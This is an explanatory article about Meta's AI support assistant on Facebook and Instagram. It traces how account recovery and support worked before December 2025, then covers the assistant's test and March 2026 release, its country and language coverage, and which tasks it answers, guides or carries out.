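# The Meta AI Support Assistant on Facebook and Instagram: What It Does and How It Was Rolled Out

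## How Facebook and Instagram users got help before December 2025

The Meta AI support assistant is a chatbot for people with a problem on their own Facebook or Instagram account. It answers questions, guides them through steps and, if they wish, carries out some requests for them, according to Meta's *Customer support* page. Meta, which owns both services, began testing the assistant in December 2025 and released it widely in March 2026.

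Before December 2025, support on Facebook and Instagram ran mostly without staff. Users could read articles in Meta's Help Center or fill in a form to report something or appeal a decision. Those who had lost an account to a hacker could try an automated recovery page. From 2023, users who paid for a monthly Meta Verified subscription could also chat with a support agent.

### Proving that an account is yours

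Account recovery is how someone who cannot log in shows that an account is theirs and gets back into it. *Designing Account Security Across Our Apps* (2022), by Gleicher and Almendares, then Meta's heads of security policy and of support, describes the company's two-step process. Meta's systems first check the request for suspicious signals and may set a challenge, such as submitting a copy of an ID or entering a code sent to a device the owner has used before. If the request passes, Meta sends help, usually a password reset link, to a "contact point", which is the email address or phone number in the account's settings.

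The second step works only if the contact point still belongs to the owner. For example, if a thief logs in to a Facebook account, changes the password and replaces the owner's email address with his own, any reset link the owner requests will go to the thief.

Dana and the thief can both claim the account, and the thief has the better case on the account's own records because he knows the password and can read mail sent to the listed address. Dana has other evidence, such as her passport, the laptop she has used to log in for years and her old inbox, but a person or a program has to collect and judge it. Gleicher and Almendares reported that people were twice as likely to recover a Facebook account if their contact points were up to date, and that one in four compromised Facebook accounts began with the takeover of a contact point. If the thief got into Dana's account that way, he also has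 access to her old inbox.

Meta could make the checks easier to pass, which would help Dana but also let more attackers into other people's accounts. Strict checks, however, keep innocent people out of their own accounts. Gleicher and Almendares called this a "tricky balance". Attackers also regularly target the support systems themselves.

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or an authenticator app. It stops a thief who has only the password, but a thief who is already in the account can turn it on to keep the owner out. NPR's *Your Facebook Account Was Hacked. Getting Help May Take Weeks — Or $299* (2021) describes such a case. Angela McNamara, who lives outside Toronto, learned from three successive emails that someone was trying to log in to her Facebook account, that her password had changed, and that her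 account now had 2FA. She tried a backup code and a password reset, but neither worked.

Logged-in support is help for a user who has already signed in to the account, for example to change a privacy setting. The login is enough proof of identity for most purposes. Logged-out support, which Dana needs, is help for a person who cannot sign in. Meta then has to establish who owns the account before it can safely change anything.

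### Help Center articles

Anyone could read the Help Center, and Meta sent most people there first. Meta still describes it as the quickest way for users who do not subscribe to Meta Verified to find support. Its articles cover settings, privacy, security and how to report content. They give instructions but cannot change anything on an account, and many of the instructions help only readers who can log in.

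Meta's *If your account was hacked or someone is using it*, for example, lists signs of a hack, including a changed email address or password and messages that the owner did not write. It then directs the owner to the Facebook or Instagram Help Center to change the password and review recent logins. Dana recognizes the signs, but she can't take either step without access to her account.

A note at the end of the article is more useful to Dana. When someone changes the email address on an account, Meta sends the previous address a message with a link that reverses the change. If she still controls her old inbox and spots the message, she may be able to undo the theft herself. If the thief also controls the inbox, he can delete the message before she sees it. One user complained to a state attorney general that a hacker had taken over both their Facebook and email accounts, changed the email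 address on the Facebook account and deleted the phone number. The complaint appears in the National Association of Attorneys General's (NAAG's) *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), a letter to Meta from 41 US attorneys general.

People who gave up on the help articles could not phone instead, because Meta has no general public phone number for customer service. NPR found that in 2021, callers to Facebook's headquarters reached a recording that turned them away. Fraudsters had noticed the lack of phone support years earlier. NPR (2017) called a number that purported to be Facebook customer service, became suspicious, and passed it to Pindrop, a company that specializes in combating phone fraud. When a Pindrop researcher called and posed as a locked-out user, a man who gave his name as "Steven" thanked him for calling Facebook. Meta warns that phone numbers presented as its customer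 service line are potentially scams.

### Report and appeal forms

Users could fill out forms to report posts or accounts that they thought broke Meta's rules, which could lead Meta to shut down an account. They could also use forms to appeal when Meta removed their post or disabled their account, and an appeal could lead Meta to restore the account.

Neither form was well suited to a stolen account. Meta told the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions, that when users report an account, it looks at the profile picture, the name, the record of past violations and a limited number of recent posts (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). None of these shows who is using the account. Dana's friends can report her account as a fake, but it still has her name and years of her posts. Many friends of the user who had lost both Facebook and email reported that account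 as fake, and Facebook replied that it did not violate the community standards.

If instead a report succeeds, or Meta's own systems catch the thief posting something forbidden, Meta disables the account. The thief can no longer trick Dana's friends, but her account is now banned as well as stolen. An appeal against a ban mainly concerns whether the account broke the rules, and hers did, so she has to show both that she owns it and that somebody else wrote the posts.

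Several of the complaints that NAAG sent to Meta follow this pattern. In April 2023, a hacker took over a business owner's personal account and business pages, ran inappropriate ads, charged $500 to the business's bank account and got the Facebook account suspended. The owner got the money back but heard nothing after sending Facebook an ID and a completed form. Facebook disabled another user's 15-year-old account in April 2022, and the user spent about two years sending letters, making phone calls and submitting appeal forms without a reply.

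The Oversight Board heard similar complaints on a larger scale in its 2026 case about a permanently disabled Instagram account, which drew more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many commenters wrote that they could not appeal or had never received an explanation. Many thought software had made the decision with no human involved, even on appeal. Some had lost their accounts after strangers took them over and misused them. The comments cannot show how often appeals fail, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. Some may also describe events after December 2025, but the Board said its members had received complaints of this kind since 2020.

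### The recovery page for hacked accounts

People who could not log in could use Facebook's page for reporting a hacked account to get the account back, which is what Dana needs. In 2021, Facebook instructed them to upload a copy of a driver's license or passport. Facebook used software and human reviewers to check the documents, and told NPR that it had fewer people available to do this because of the pandemic.

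The users NPR interviewed had trouble with every step. Jessie Marsala, who lives outside Chicago, sent in the forms "morning, noon and night" and got no answer. Victoria Floriani of Jersey City spent two weeks trying, and the system accepted her license only after she covered everything except her name and photo with a Post-it note, a trick she found on Reddit. NPR received only 19 emails from listeners with hacked or disabled accounts in July 2021, and Facebook maintained that it had seen no recent increase in hacking. But in these stories the process broke down at the same point, after people had submitted proof of identity and could not find out what had happened to it.

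In 2022 Meta opened instagram.com/hacked, which guided people through recovery steps for a hacked account, a forgotten password, lost access to two-factor authentication or a disabled account. Instagram also let locked-out users pick two friends on the service to confirm who they were. This gave owners a way back in even if a thief had changed the account's email address, and a thief could not easily recruit two of the owner's friends. On Facebook, people could in certain cases use a contact point that had recently been removed from the account. Gleicher and Almendares reported that in 2022 Meta helped eight times as many people a day as the year before to get back into Facebook without their listed contact points. They did not give the 2021 figure, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

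Dana's most promising option on the page is to use a recently removed address. If Facebook offers it and she still has access to her old inbox, she can get a link there. Otherwise, she has to upload her license and wait.

Complaints about the page continued after these changes. In 2024 a user told an attorney general that a hacker had changed the email and removed the phone number on their account, and that the online methods were "all dead-ends". Engadget's *How small claims court became Meta's customer service hotline*, from the same year, described automated tools that led to dead links, or to emails that did not work once a thief had changed the account's details. In February 2023, Tammy Baldwin, a US senator, and Joshua Kaul, Wisconsin's attorney general, wrote to Meta about small businesses facing a "seemingly endless customer service loop" and owners who lost income for weeks or months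 (Baldwin and Kaul, 2023). GeekWire reported on one such owner, Tiffany White, a jewelry seller near Seattle with nearly 53,000 followers on her business page, who spent two months on Meta's automated processes and many emails without success.

### Live chat, first as a free test and then for subscribers

Meta had tried putting locked-out users in touch with people. Telangana Today's *Meta tests live chat support for people locked out of their accounts* (2021) reported in December of that year that Meta was testing live chat with some English-speaking Facebook users. The test covered users locked out because of unusual activity or because Facebook had suspended them for breaking its rules. Meta described it as the first live help Facebook had offered to people locked out of their accounts. A separate test for creators in the United States ran on a support site that required a Facebook login,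 so creators who had lost that login could not use it.

Meta expanded the free test, offering the chat to over a million people in nine countries in October 2022, and planned to reach more than 30 countries, according to Gleicher and Almendares. They reported "positive results" but did not say how many people used the chat or how many got their accounts back. Dana could have used the chat only if Facebook happened to show her the option.

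In February 2023 Meta began to sell access to support staff through Meta Verified, a subscription that also included a verified badge and monitoring for impersonators. Meta (2023) described the support as "access to a real person for common account issues". The subscription cost $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through the phone apps. It launched first in Australia and New Zealand, then in the US in March and the UK and Canada in May, and in June Meta announced a rollout to most markets. Subscribers had to be at least 18, have an account with some posting history and submit a government ID that matched the name and photo on their profile. Businesses could not apply at first, but Meta later extended the subscription to them.

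Those conditions are a problem for someone in Dana's position, who cannot subscribe from the stolen account because she cannot log in to it. She could subscribe from her Instagram account, if she has one, or open a new profile, though that might not have enough posting history to qualify. Even then, Meta limits the benefits, "including support access", to the subscribed profile, so on a strict reading her subscription would not cover help with the stolen account.

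Two cases from California suggest that agents did not always apply the limit strictly. Koury and Sierra (2024) reported both cases for the television station KGO in *Paying Meta for 'Verified' Facebook customer service still can't restore stolen account*. In one, Tova Ridgway had tried for months to recover her Facebook account and had gone to Meta's headquarters. She then paid $14.99 for a month of Meta Verified, and an agent on chat restored the account within a day.

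Daniel Gomez heard about her and paid too. Hackers had used his Facebook profile to set up a fake Instagram account, and Meta suspended him along with the fake account. He paid for three months and had nearly two dozen chats. In one, the agent asked whether he was calling about bullying, then advised him to submit an appeal at Facebook.com, which sent him back to the automated pages where he had started. The reporters concluded from the transcripts that he had been dealing with a mix of humans and bots. He got a verified badge on Instagram but did not get his Facebook account back.

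Two cases are little evidence of how often the chat worked, but other users also reported failures. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board had created a new account just to buy Meta Verified and still got no meaningful help. Some found that Meta then disabled the new account too, because it forbids people from opening another account after a ban. Even so, Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* described paying as the best option available in December 2025, but reported that many users found the chat unable to deal with more complex problems.

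### Headsets, courts and attorneys general

In 2021, some users who had run out of official ways to get help bought a virtual reality headset from Oculus, a company owned by Facebook, to reach its separate customer support. McNamara ordered a headset she never meant to use, got her account back and returned it. By 2024, Reddit users were reporting that the trick no longer worked.

Other users sued Meta in small claims courts, where filing usually costs under $100 and nobody needs a lawyer. Engadget interviewed five people who had done so. In three of the cases, the plaintiffs got back at least one account. One plaintiff, the owner of a massage business in California, also won $7,268.65 in damages. Courts dismissed two of the suits.

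The closest real case to Dana's is Ray Palena's. A hacker had changed the email address and phone number on his Facebook account and was running scam listings under his name. Palena sued in San Mateo, California, and flew there from New Jersey for the hearing. The password reset link arrived less than half an hour before the hearing was due to start. Getting the account back took eight months and cost him about $700. Meta was evidently able to restore the account, but Palena had lacked a way to get an employee to look at it. Press attention could have the same effect as a lawsuit. After NPR contacted Facebook about its listeners, the company sent two of them links to unlock their accounts.

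Many people also turned to their state's attorney general, since some of those offices would contact Meta for them. The volume of requests led the attorneys general to send the letter of March 5, 2024, in which they told Meta, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company." New York's office received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023, and 128 in January 2024 alone, roughly double the monthly average for 2023. NAAG listed increases between 2022 and 2023 of 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois, but did not give the underlying counts.

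These figures count complaints, and takeovers may have risen more slowly. Reddit users were recommending the "AG method" to one another, which would have raised the number of complaints even if takeovers had not increased. The attorneys general noted that the rise came around the time Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the two were connected. They asked Meta for its staffing levels and the number of takeovers over five years, which would have helped settle the question.

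Meta's public replies tended to stress prevention. In 2024 it told Engadget that it invested heavily in security systems and user education and provided channels for reporting access problems. It had been a little more candid in 2021, when spokesperson Gabby Curtis acknowledged to NPR that the company needed "to keep improving in this area". Meta was plainest on December 4, 2025, when it admitted that "support hasn't always met expectations" in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, which announced a new support hub and the first test of the assistant.

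## From the first test to general release, December 2025 to March 2026

Meta began testing the assistant with some Facebook users on December 4, 2025, and opened it to Facebook and Instagram users in most of the world on March 19, 2026. In March, the assistant could also help people who were unable to log in, but only in certain cases in the US and Canada.

### The support hub and the first test

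The support hub is a page inside the Facebook and Instagram apps that gathers Meta's support tools. On December 4, Meta began rolling it out worldwide on iPhones and Android phones. Users could report an account problem there or look for answers with a search tool that ran on Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot.

Meta described the assistant as new technology for "instant, personalized help" with recovering an account, updating settings or managing a profile. A spokesperson told Engadget that it was in the "early stages of testing" and that only some Facebook users, in various parts of the world, had it. They could find it through the hub. Instagram users got the hub but not the assistant, and Meta said only that it was exploring bringing the assistant to other apps.

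The hub's AI search and the assistant were easy to confuse. Engadget called the search an "AI chat feature" for questions about accounts and Meta's policies, and Instagram users could already use it in December. The assistant was supposed to go further and deal with the user's own account.

Meta did not promise human help with either feature. Engadget could not tell whether the assistant would let people talk to someone who worked for Meta. Social Media Today, a trade publication, warned that hub users would not necessarily reach a person. Engadget considered a Meta Verified subscription the most reliable way to get live support.

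Dana could not open the hub from her stolen account because she would have to log in first. For people who cannot log in, the spokesperson pointed Engadget to Meta's recovery page outside the apps. The changes to account recovery were therefore the part of the December announcement that mattered most to her.

### Changes to account recovery

Meta had improved the text messages and emails that warn people about risky activity on their accounts. An early warning could let Dana undo a change to the account's email address before the thief does more damage. A text could reach her even if the thief controls her inbox, as long as her phone number is still on the account.

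Meta also reported that its systems had become better at recognizing people's usual devices and login locations. This helps Dana, who still has the laptop she has used for years, while the thief probably has no such device. A familiar location is weaker evidence than a familiar device, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another city or country. People in Taiwan, for example, used VPNs to get Meta AI before it was available there (Rocky, 2025, *Meta AI is now officially live in Taiwan*).

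The recovery steps now adapted to the person's situation, with what Meta called "clearer guidance and simpler verification". Meta gave no examples, but the change makes sense because someone who has forgotten a password and still reads mail at the listed address needs only a reset link, while Dana needs a different kind of proof.

One new kind of proof was an optional selfie video. Unlike a reset link, it does not depend on the contact details in the account's settings, which the thief has already replaced. Meta did not say in the announcement what it would compare the video with. If Meta uses photos on the account, the video could work well for Dana, whose profile has years of pictures of her, but it would not help much if the account belonged to a shop and showed only jewelry.

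The trade-off that Gleicher and Almendares described in 2022 remained after these changes. Whether simpler verification helps owners more than it helps attackers depends on how well the checks work, and Meta published no error rates for those checks.

Meta also said that people appealing after it had disabled their accounts by mistake now faced fewer steps, and that AI sped up decisions in eligible cases, though it did not say which cases were eligible. These changes could matter to Dana if the thief's posts get her account banned.

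The remaining measures were for people who still had access to their accounts. Meta had redesigned Security Checkup, a Facebook tool for finding and fixing weaknesses in an account's security. The company also promoted passkeys, which it had introduced on Facebook and Messenger earlier in 2025. Passkeys let people sign in with a fingerprint, a face scan or their device's PIN.

### The release on March 19

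Meta (2026) announced the general release in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* and added the same news to the top of its December announcement. The assistant was coming to the Facebook and Instagram apps on iOS and Android. People could also use it on desktop through the two apps' Help Centers, which until then had mostly offered articles.

Meta made bigger claims for the assistant than it had in December. It said the assistant could resolve account problems "from start to finish" and, if the user wished, carry out some requests, such as resetting a password or reporting a scam. These actions were available only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow "in the future".

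Meta did not disclose how many people took part in the test or what the results were, apart from a general remark that most people who gave feedback were positive. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the assistant was ready for a release on this scale.

Meta announced the release alongside a plan to use more AI and fewer outside vendors to enforce its content rules. RTÉ focused on that plan in its headline, *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. Social Media Today treated the assistant as part of the same shift and wrote that it would reduce the number of queries reaching Meta's human team. Meta emphasized quick answers at any hour and said that people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts.

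### Which countries the release left out

Meta first presented the release as global, and the press described it that way. Business Today's *Meta brings AI support assistant for faster Facebook and Instagram fixes* (2026), published in India on the morning of March 20, reported that the assistant had started to roll out globally. Social Media Today wrote that all Facebook and Instagram users would have access to it.

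About 17 hours after the Business Today article, at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on March 20, Meta corrected its announcement to say that the assistant was rolling out "in countries and territories where Meta AI is currently available". Meta explained only that it had made the change "to reflect availability". The summary at the top of the post still has the word "globally".

Meta's product page for the assistant still tells logged-in users that it is "available globally for all user support topics", and the Indian edition has the same wording. The product page does not mention that the release had a limit.

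Meta did not publish a list of the countries it had left out, so the only way to identify them is to check where Meta AI was unavailable. There cannot have been many, because around the time of the release Meta said Meta AI was available in more than 200 countries and territories across its apps and the web.

The European Union qualified for the support assistant in March 2026, although it might not have a year or so earlier. Meta launched Meta AI in the US in 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until March 2025, a delay it blamed on Europe's "complex regulatory system". Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a rollout in 41 European countries, including those in the EU, and 21 overseas territories. The rollout covered both Facebook and Instagram, so all of these places qualified for the support assistant under Meta's rule.

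South Korea did not yet have Meta AI when the support assistant was released. Joo (2026), in *"Finally landing in Korea"... Meta AI joins the AI chatbot battle*, reported in mid-May, almost two months later, that Meta AI had just launched there. Koreans could use it through the Meta AI app and website, and Joo expected Meta to add it to Facebook and Instagram later.

It is less clear whether the Korean launch also made the assistant available there. Meta's corrected sentence mentions the Facebook and Instagram apps, which could mean either that Meta AI has to be available in those apps or simply that the assistant would appear in them. On the first reading, a website launch in Seoul was not enough. On the second, it might have been enough if Meta extended the assistant to each new Meta AI country, but the word "currently" leaves that uncertain.

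Japan and Taiwan probably qualified by March, since Meta AI began rolling out in both in November 2025 on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. But Meta was adding users gradually. When Rocky checked his Facebook account in Taiwan on the day of the announcement, he found a notice that Meta AI was not yet available in his country or region. Meta also released the support assistant gradually, with no announced end date, so some people in qualifying countries may have had to wait for it.

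Meta did not explain why it offered the support tool only where its general-purpose chatbot was available. The two may share technology, or Meta may need similar legal clearance for both. Users in the excluded countries still had the support hub, which Meta had launched worldwide in December.

### Languages

The assistant appears to cover more languages than Meta AI does. Meta said the assistant was rolling out "in all languages supported by Facebook and Instagram for support topics". It did not say how many languages that was or whether the assistant worked equally well in all of them.

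By contrast, Meta listed 12 languages for text chats with Meta AI: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Hindi speakers could also write in Roman letters. Polish is not on the list, although Meta AI is available in Poland. A Facebook user in Warsaw should still be able to ask the support assistant about her privacy settings in Polish.

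The list may have been out of date, since it does not include Japanese and Meta had announced the launch in Japan months before. The gap between the two products could therefore be narrower than it looks.

### Where to find the assistant

Users can find the assistant under Help & Settings on Facebook, and under Settings and Activity, then More Info and Support, on Instagram. Meta says it is also in the support hub in both apps and in the Help Centers on the web.

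Only the user can start a chat with the assistant, so if Dana gets an unexpected message from someone claiming to be the assistant, she can assume it is a scam. Fraudsters have long posed as Facebook's customer service. Meta also tells people to check the Facebook or Instagram app for updates on reports they have filed, and to be suspicious of emails or messages supposedly from the company.

### What people could get with and without a login

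In March 2026, the assistant's features depended on the app and on whether the person could log in. The table shows what Meta announced for countries where the assistant was available.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged in** | Answers, guidance and actions | Answers and guidance, with actions promised for later |
| **Logged out** | Help with logging in, for select cases in the US and Canada | Help with logging in, for select cases in the US and Canada |

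Suppose Dana can still log in to both accounts and wants to change who can see her posts. On Facebook, she can ask the assistant to change the setting for her. On Instagram, it can tell her where the setting is, but she has to change it herself.

The assistant might help users in the US and Canada get back into their Facebook accounts after a theft, but only in select cases, which Meta did not specify. Users elsewhere had to use the recovery page. Meta promised to add more countries and types of cases "soon". Business Today reported that the login help was limited to the US, but Meta's announcement included Canada.

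On its product page and the page's Indian edition, Meta also describes actions as "coming soon to Instagram" and login help as starting with the US and Canada. Neither version is dated, and both contain the uncorrected claim of global availability, so they are not a reliable guide to what changed after March.

The product page is also confusing about login help on Instagram. Meta said in the March announcement that it had already started offering login help for both Facebook and Instagram, but the page lists helping people regain access to their accounts under the heading "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram". A reader could conclude from this that no AI support tool could yet change anything on an Instagram account.

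A person who is locked out usually needs Meta to do something, such as send a password reset link, whereas a logged-in user who asks about a privacy setting can follow instructions. A tool that sends these links to Instagram users is acting on their accounts, even if the assistant cannot yet change settings for logged-in users. Meta still has to check the identity of people who are locked out, so a mistake can give a stranger the whole account.

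Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support (HTS), which Meta had in place by the spring of 2026. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask it to send a reset link to their email address. HTS did the same job for the same group of people as the login help announced in March, but the letter does not establish that they were the same tool, because it does not use the name "Meta AI support assistant" or give a launch date for HTS.

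## What the assistant can answer and what it can do

The assistant can answer users' questions, guide them through steps or act on their accounts. Meta lists 12 tasks for it, and at least four are actions, such as resetting a password or filing a report. The assistant can also explain why Meta removed a post and track an appeal, but Meta does not say that it decides appeals.

### Answers, guidance and actions

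Suppose Dana can log in to Facebook and doesn't want strangers to see her posts. If she asks the assistant who can see them now, she needs only an answer, and her account doesn't change. If she asks how to change the audience, the assistant can direct her to the right menu, where she makes the change herself. If she tells the assistant to change the audience and it does, it has taken an action. It also takes an action if it submits something for her, such as a report about a fake profile.

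Meta distinguishes the same three kinds of help on its product page and says the assistant acts only if the user wants it to. The distinction matters because mistakes in each kind have different consequences. Dana can check an answer against the Help Center, and wrong directions will probably lead her to a menu that isn't there. But if the assistant changes the wrong setting, she may not notice until a stranger comments on one of her posts.

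Meta's broadest promise, made in March, was that the assistant could answer "any question", with notification settings and new features as examples. According to the product page, the help is tailored to the user's account, device and recent activity. Dana might get instructions for her Android phone without saying that she has one. The assistant must have access to some information about her to do this, but Meta does not specify which information.

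### The full task list

Meta sorts the 12 tasks into four groups. A task counts as an action in the table if it changes or submits something and Meta's March announcement lists it among the requests the assistant can carry out. The table's sample requests are invented.

| Group | Task | What a user might ask | What the assistant returns or changes | Documented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and recovery | Reset a password | "I want a new password" | Options for changing the password | Action |
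| | Set up 2FA | "Turn on two-factor authentication" | Help with the setup | Unclear |
| | Regain access | "I can't get into my account" | Help with logging in, in select cases | Unclear |
| Safety and reporting | Report a scam or impersonator | "Someone is pretending to be me" | A report to Meta | Action |
| | Flag harmful content | "This post threatens my friend" | A report to Meta | Action |
| | Track a report | "What happened to my report?" | The report's progress | Information |
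| Privacy and settings | Manage privacy controls | "Only friends should see my posts" | A changed setting | Action |
| | Update notification preferences | "Stop telling me about birthdays" | Directions or a changed setting | Unclear |
| | Change contact information | "I have a new phone number" | Directions or changed contact details | Unclear |
| Content and appeals | Understand a decision | "Why did you remove my post?" | An explanation | Information |
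| | Learn about appeal options | "Can I appeal?" | The available options | Information |
| | Track an appeal | "Is there a decision yet?" | The appeal's progress | Information |

Meta's own wording makes the assistant look more active than this. The March announcement lists five things the assistant can take action on, but one of them only makes it easier to find information about why Meta took content down, what the appeal options are and what happens next.

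### Security and recovery

Resetting a password is the best-documented task in this group. Meta lists it as an action, and the product page shows a dialog box with options for changing the password. Meta does not explain the rest of the process. Dana might type the new password into the chat, enter it in a separate form or follow a link sent to her email. A separate form would be safer than the chat because it would keep the password out of the chat history.

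The assistant probably cannot set up 2FA without the user's help. To use codes from an authenticator app, the user has to connect the app to their account and enter a code to show that it works. The assistant could open the right screen or explain each step. The March announcement does not list 2FA among the actions the assistant can take, so it is safer to assume that the assistant only gives guidance on it.

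Meta gives the least detail about account recovery, the task that someone with a stolen account needs most. On the product page, Meta promises to "help you regain access to your account", which could mean anything from pointing a user to the recovery page to checking their identity and sending a reset link. Pointing someone to the page requires no proof of ownership, but sending a link to a new address is safe only if Meta has first established that the account is theirs. The Instagram takeovers of April and May 2026 happened after this kind of check failed.

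### Safety and reporting

If a stranger copies Dana's profile picture and starts messaging her friends under her name, she can tell the assistant about the fake profile, and it can file a report. The product page shows a report form inside the chat window, so she may not have to find the form herself. It is unclear whether the assistant fills in the form from what she has already written or whether she has to start again.

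The assistant's part ends once it has submitted the report. Meta still has to decide whether the profile breaks its rules, and it plans to give more of that work to other AI systems over the next few years. Meta does not say that a report filed through the assistant gets a faster or more thorough review than one filed through the ordinary form.

This limits what the assistant can do about a stolen account. Dana's friends could use it to report her account, but a better reporting form would not help her if the review were based on the wrong evidence.

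Users can also ask the assistant about the progress of their reports. Meta does not say how much detail they get. An update could be as brief as "We are reviewing your report," but Dana would learn more from one explaining that Meta had compared the two profiles and found no impersonation.

### Privacy and settings

Meta clearly describes changing privacy settings as something the assistant can do, but it is less consistent about notifications. The product page says the assistant can "update notification preferences", which sounds like an action, but the March announcement gives notification settings as an example of something users can ask about. The assistant may both change these settings and answer questions about them, or it may only explain where they are.

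Changes to contact information are more serious. The March announcement lists "updating profile settings" among the actions but does not specify whether this covers the email address and phone number that Meta uses for account recovery. If it does, a thief who has logged in to Dana's account could ask the assistant to replace her email address with his.

The thief could already do this in the ordinary settings, so the assistant need not make Dana less safe, as long as it applies the same safeguards. Meta has not confirmed that the assistant asks for a password first, or that the old address still gets a link to reverse a change made through the assistant.

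#### Worked example: changing who can see Facebook posts

Dana wants only her friends to see her posts. Meta documents how this process begins and what kind of change results, but leaves out much of what happens in between.

1. Dana opens the assistant from Help & Settings on Facebook. Meta documents this step.
2. She types, "Only my friends should see my posts." Meta tells users to describe the issue in their own words, so she does not need to know the name of the setting.
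3. The assistant works out which posts she means. Meta does not describe this step. Facebook has separate controls for the audience of future posts and of old ones, and Dana's request could apply to either.
4. The assistant asks her to confirm the change. This step is a guess. Meta says the assistant acts if the user would like it to, which could mean that Dana has to press a button or that her request is enough.
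5. The assistant changes the setting. Meta lists managing privacy settings as an action, and the product page shows a chat with a message about updating the visibility of Facebook posts.
6. Dana opens her privacy settings and checks the result. Meta does not mention this step, but she can do it without the assistant.

A misunderstanding is most likely at the third step. If the assistant changes only the audience for future posts, it has done only part of what Dana asked. If it then tells her that her settings are up to date, she might think her old holiday photos are private too.

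### Content decisions and appeals

When Meta removes a post, the assistant can explain the decision and the user's options. It can also report on an appeal already under way. Meta's *Appealed content* page describes the review and mentions no role for the assistant in deciding the appeal.

#### Worked example: asking why a post was removed

Dana receives a scam message and posts a screenshot of it to warn her friends. Meta removes the post for breaking its rules on fraud.

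1. Meta notifies Dana that it has removed the post. She can accept the decision or disagree and request another review. Meta documents this step, which does not require the assistant.
2. Dana asks the assistant why the post is gone. The product page shows a chat with an explanation of removed content and an option to request a review. Meta does not say how specific the explanation is.
3. She chooses to request a review. Meta does not describe what happens next in the chat. The assistant might submit the request itself, or it might send her to the ordinary appeal screen. It is also unclear whether she can add that the post was a warning.
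4. Meta reviews the post again. Other people on Facebook cannot see it in the meantime.
5. If the reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If the reviewer disagrees, the post goes to another reviewer, who makes the decision.
6. Dana asks the assistant whether there is any news. Meta lists tracking appeals as one of its tasks, but does not show what an update looks like.

Under this procedure, Dana's post returns only if two reviewers in a row side with her. Her best argument is that she was warning people about the scam, so it matters a lot whether the reviewers see her explanation. In June 2026, the Oversight Board recommended that users be able to give written reasons for an appeal. If Dana explains herself to the assistant but it doesn't pass her explanation on, she may wrongly think the reviewers have seen it.

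Some users cannot get a review. Meta offers appeals for most types of violation, but not for those with extreme safety concerns, such as images of child exploitation. Meta also warns that it may not be able to review everything during busy periods. The assistant can explain these limits, but nothing Meta has published suggests that the assistant can make exceptions.

#### Whether the explanation is right

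Meta does not say how the assistant works out why a post was removed. It might look up the record of the decision and tell Dana which rule Meta applied and what triggered it. Or it might read her post, compare it with the public rules and suggest a likely reason. That explanation could sound just as convincing even if Meta removed the post for a different reason.

The Oversight Board thought that Meta's AI assistants could help by explaining rules to users "at key moments", but stressed that their answers had to match the underlying policies. This could be difficult because some of Meta's own pages conflict. Meta gives users strikes for breaking its rules and penalizes those who get too many. In the same decision, the Board found one Meta page that set a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes and another that set it at ten. If Dana asks the assistant how many strikes she can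 get before this happens, it could give her either number and cite Meta for it.

The Board also found that Meta does not publish all the restrictions that can come before a ban on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live for a time. The assistant could therefore give an Instagram user who asks about a 30-day suspension an answer that applies only to Facebook.

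### Who decides an appeal over a disabled account

An appeal over a disabled account has higher stakes than an appeal over a post because the user may lose everything on the account. In March, Meta gave these appeals as an example of the "highest risk and most critical decisions", in which people would continue to play a key role.

Meta's March statement does not promise that a person will read every appeal. People could play a key role by designing the system, checking a sample of its decisions and handling only the hardest cases. Meta had also said in December that AI helped speed up some appeals, which is consistent with the March statement. But a user who reads the March statement might reasonably expect more human involvement.

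Constantin (2026) gave a different account of Meta's plans in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writing that Meta had said in March it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals. She also reported that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. The layoffs make it harder to assume that a person reads the appeals, though they do not prove that no one does.

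Constantin's article summarizes a New York Times investigation into accounts that Meta had disabled. One case involved Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

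Another user, Athenia Rodney, had a case closer to Dana's. Hackers had seized the accounts of her group, JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the Times intervened. An assistant that could track her appeal would have reduced her uncertainty, but she needed someone to look at the evidence that she had been hacked.

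These cases do not show whether a person or a program rejected the appeals. Hanson waited a week, which is long enough for either. The Oversight Board heard from users whose appeals failed within moments, which points more strongly to automation. The Board noted that these accounts were anecdotal. It argued that an appeal is not effective if Meta only repeats the same automated process. It accepted that AI could improve reviews, but wanted Meta to prioritize human review in edge cases.

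Meta disputes that AI makes enforcement worse. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools catch 10% more violations than human reviewers do, with 13% fewer errors. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times raised. Both points concern the original bans rather than who considered the appeals of users like Hanson.

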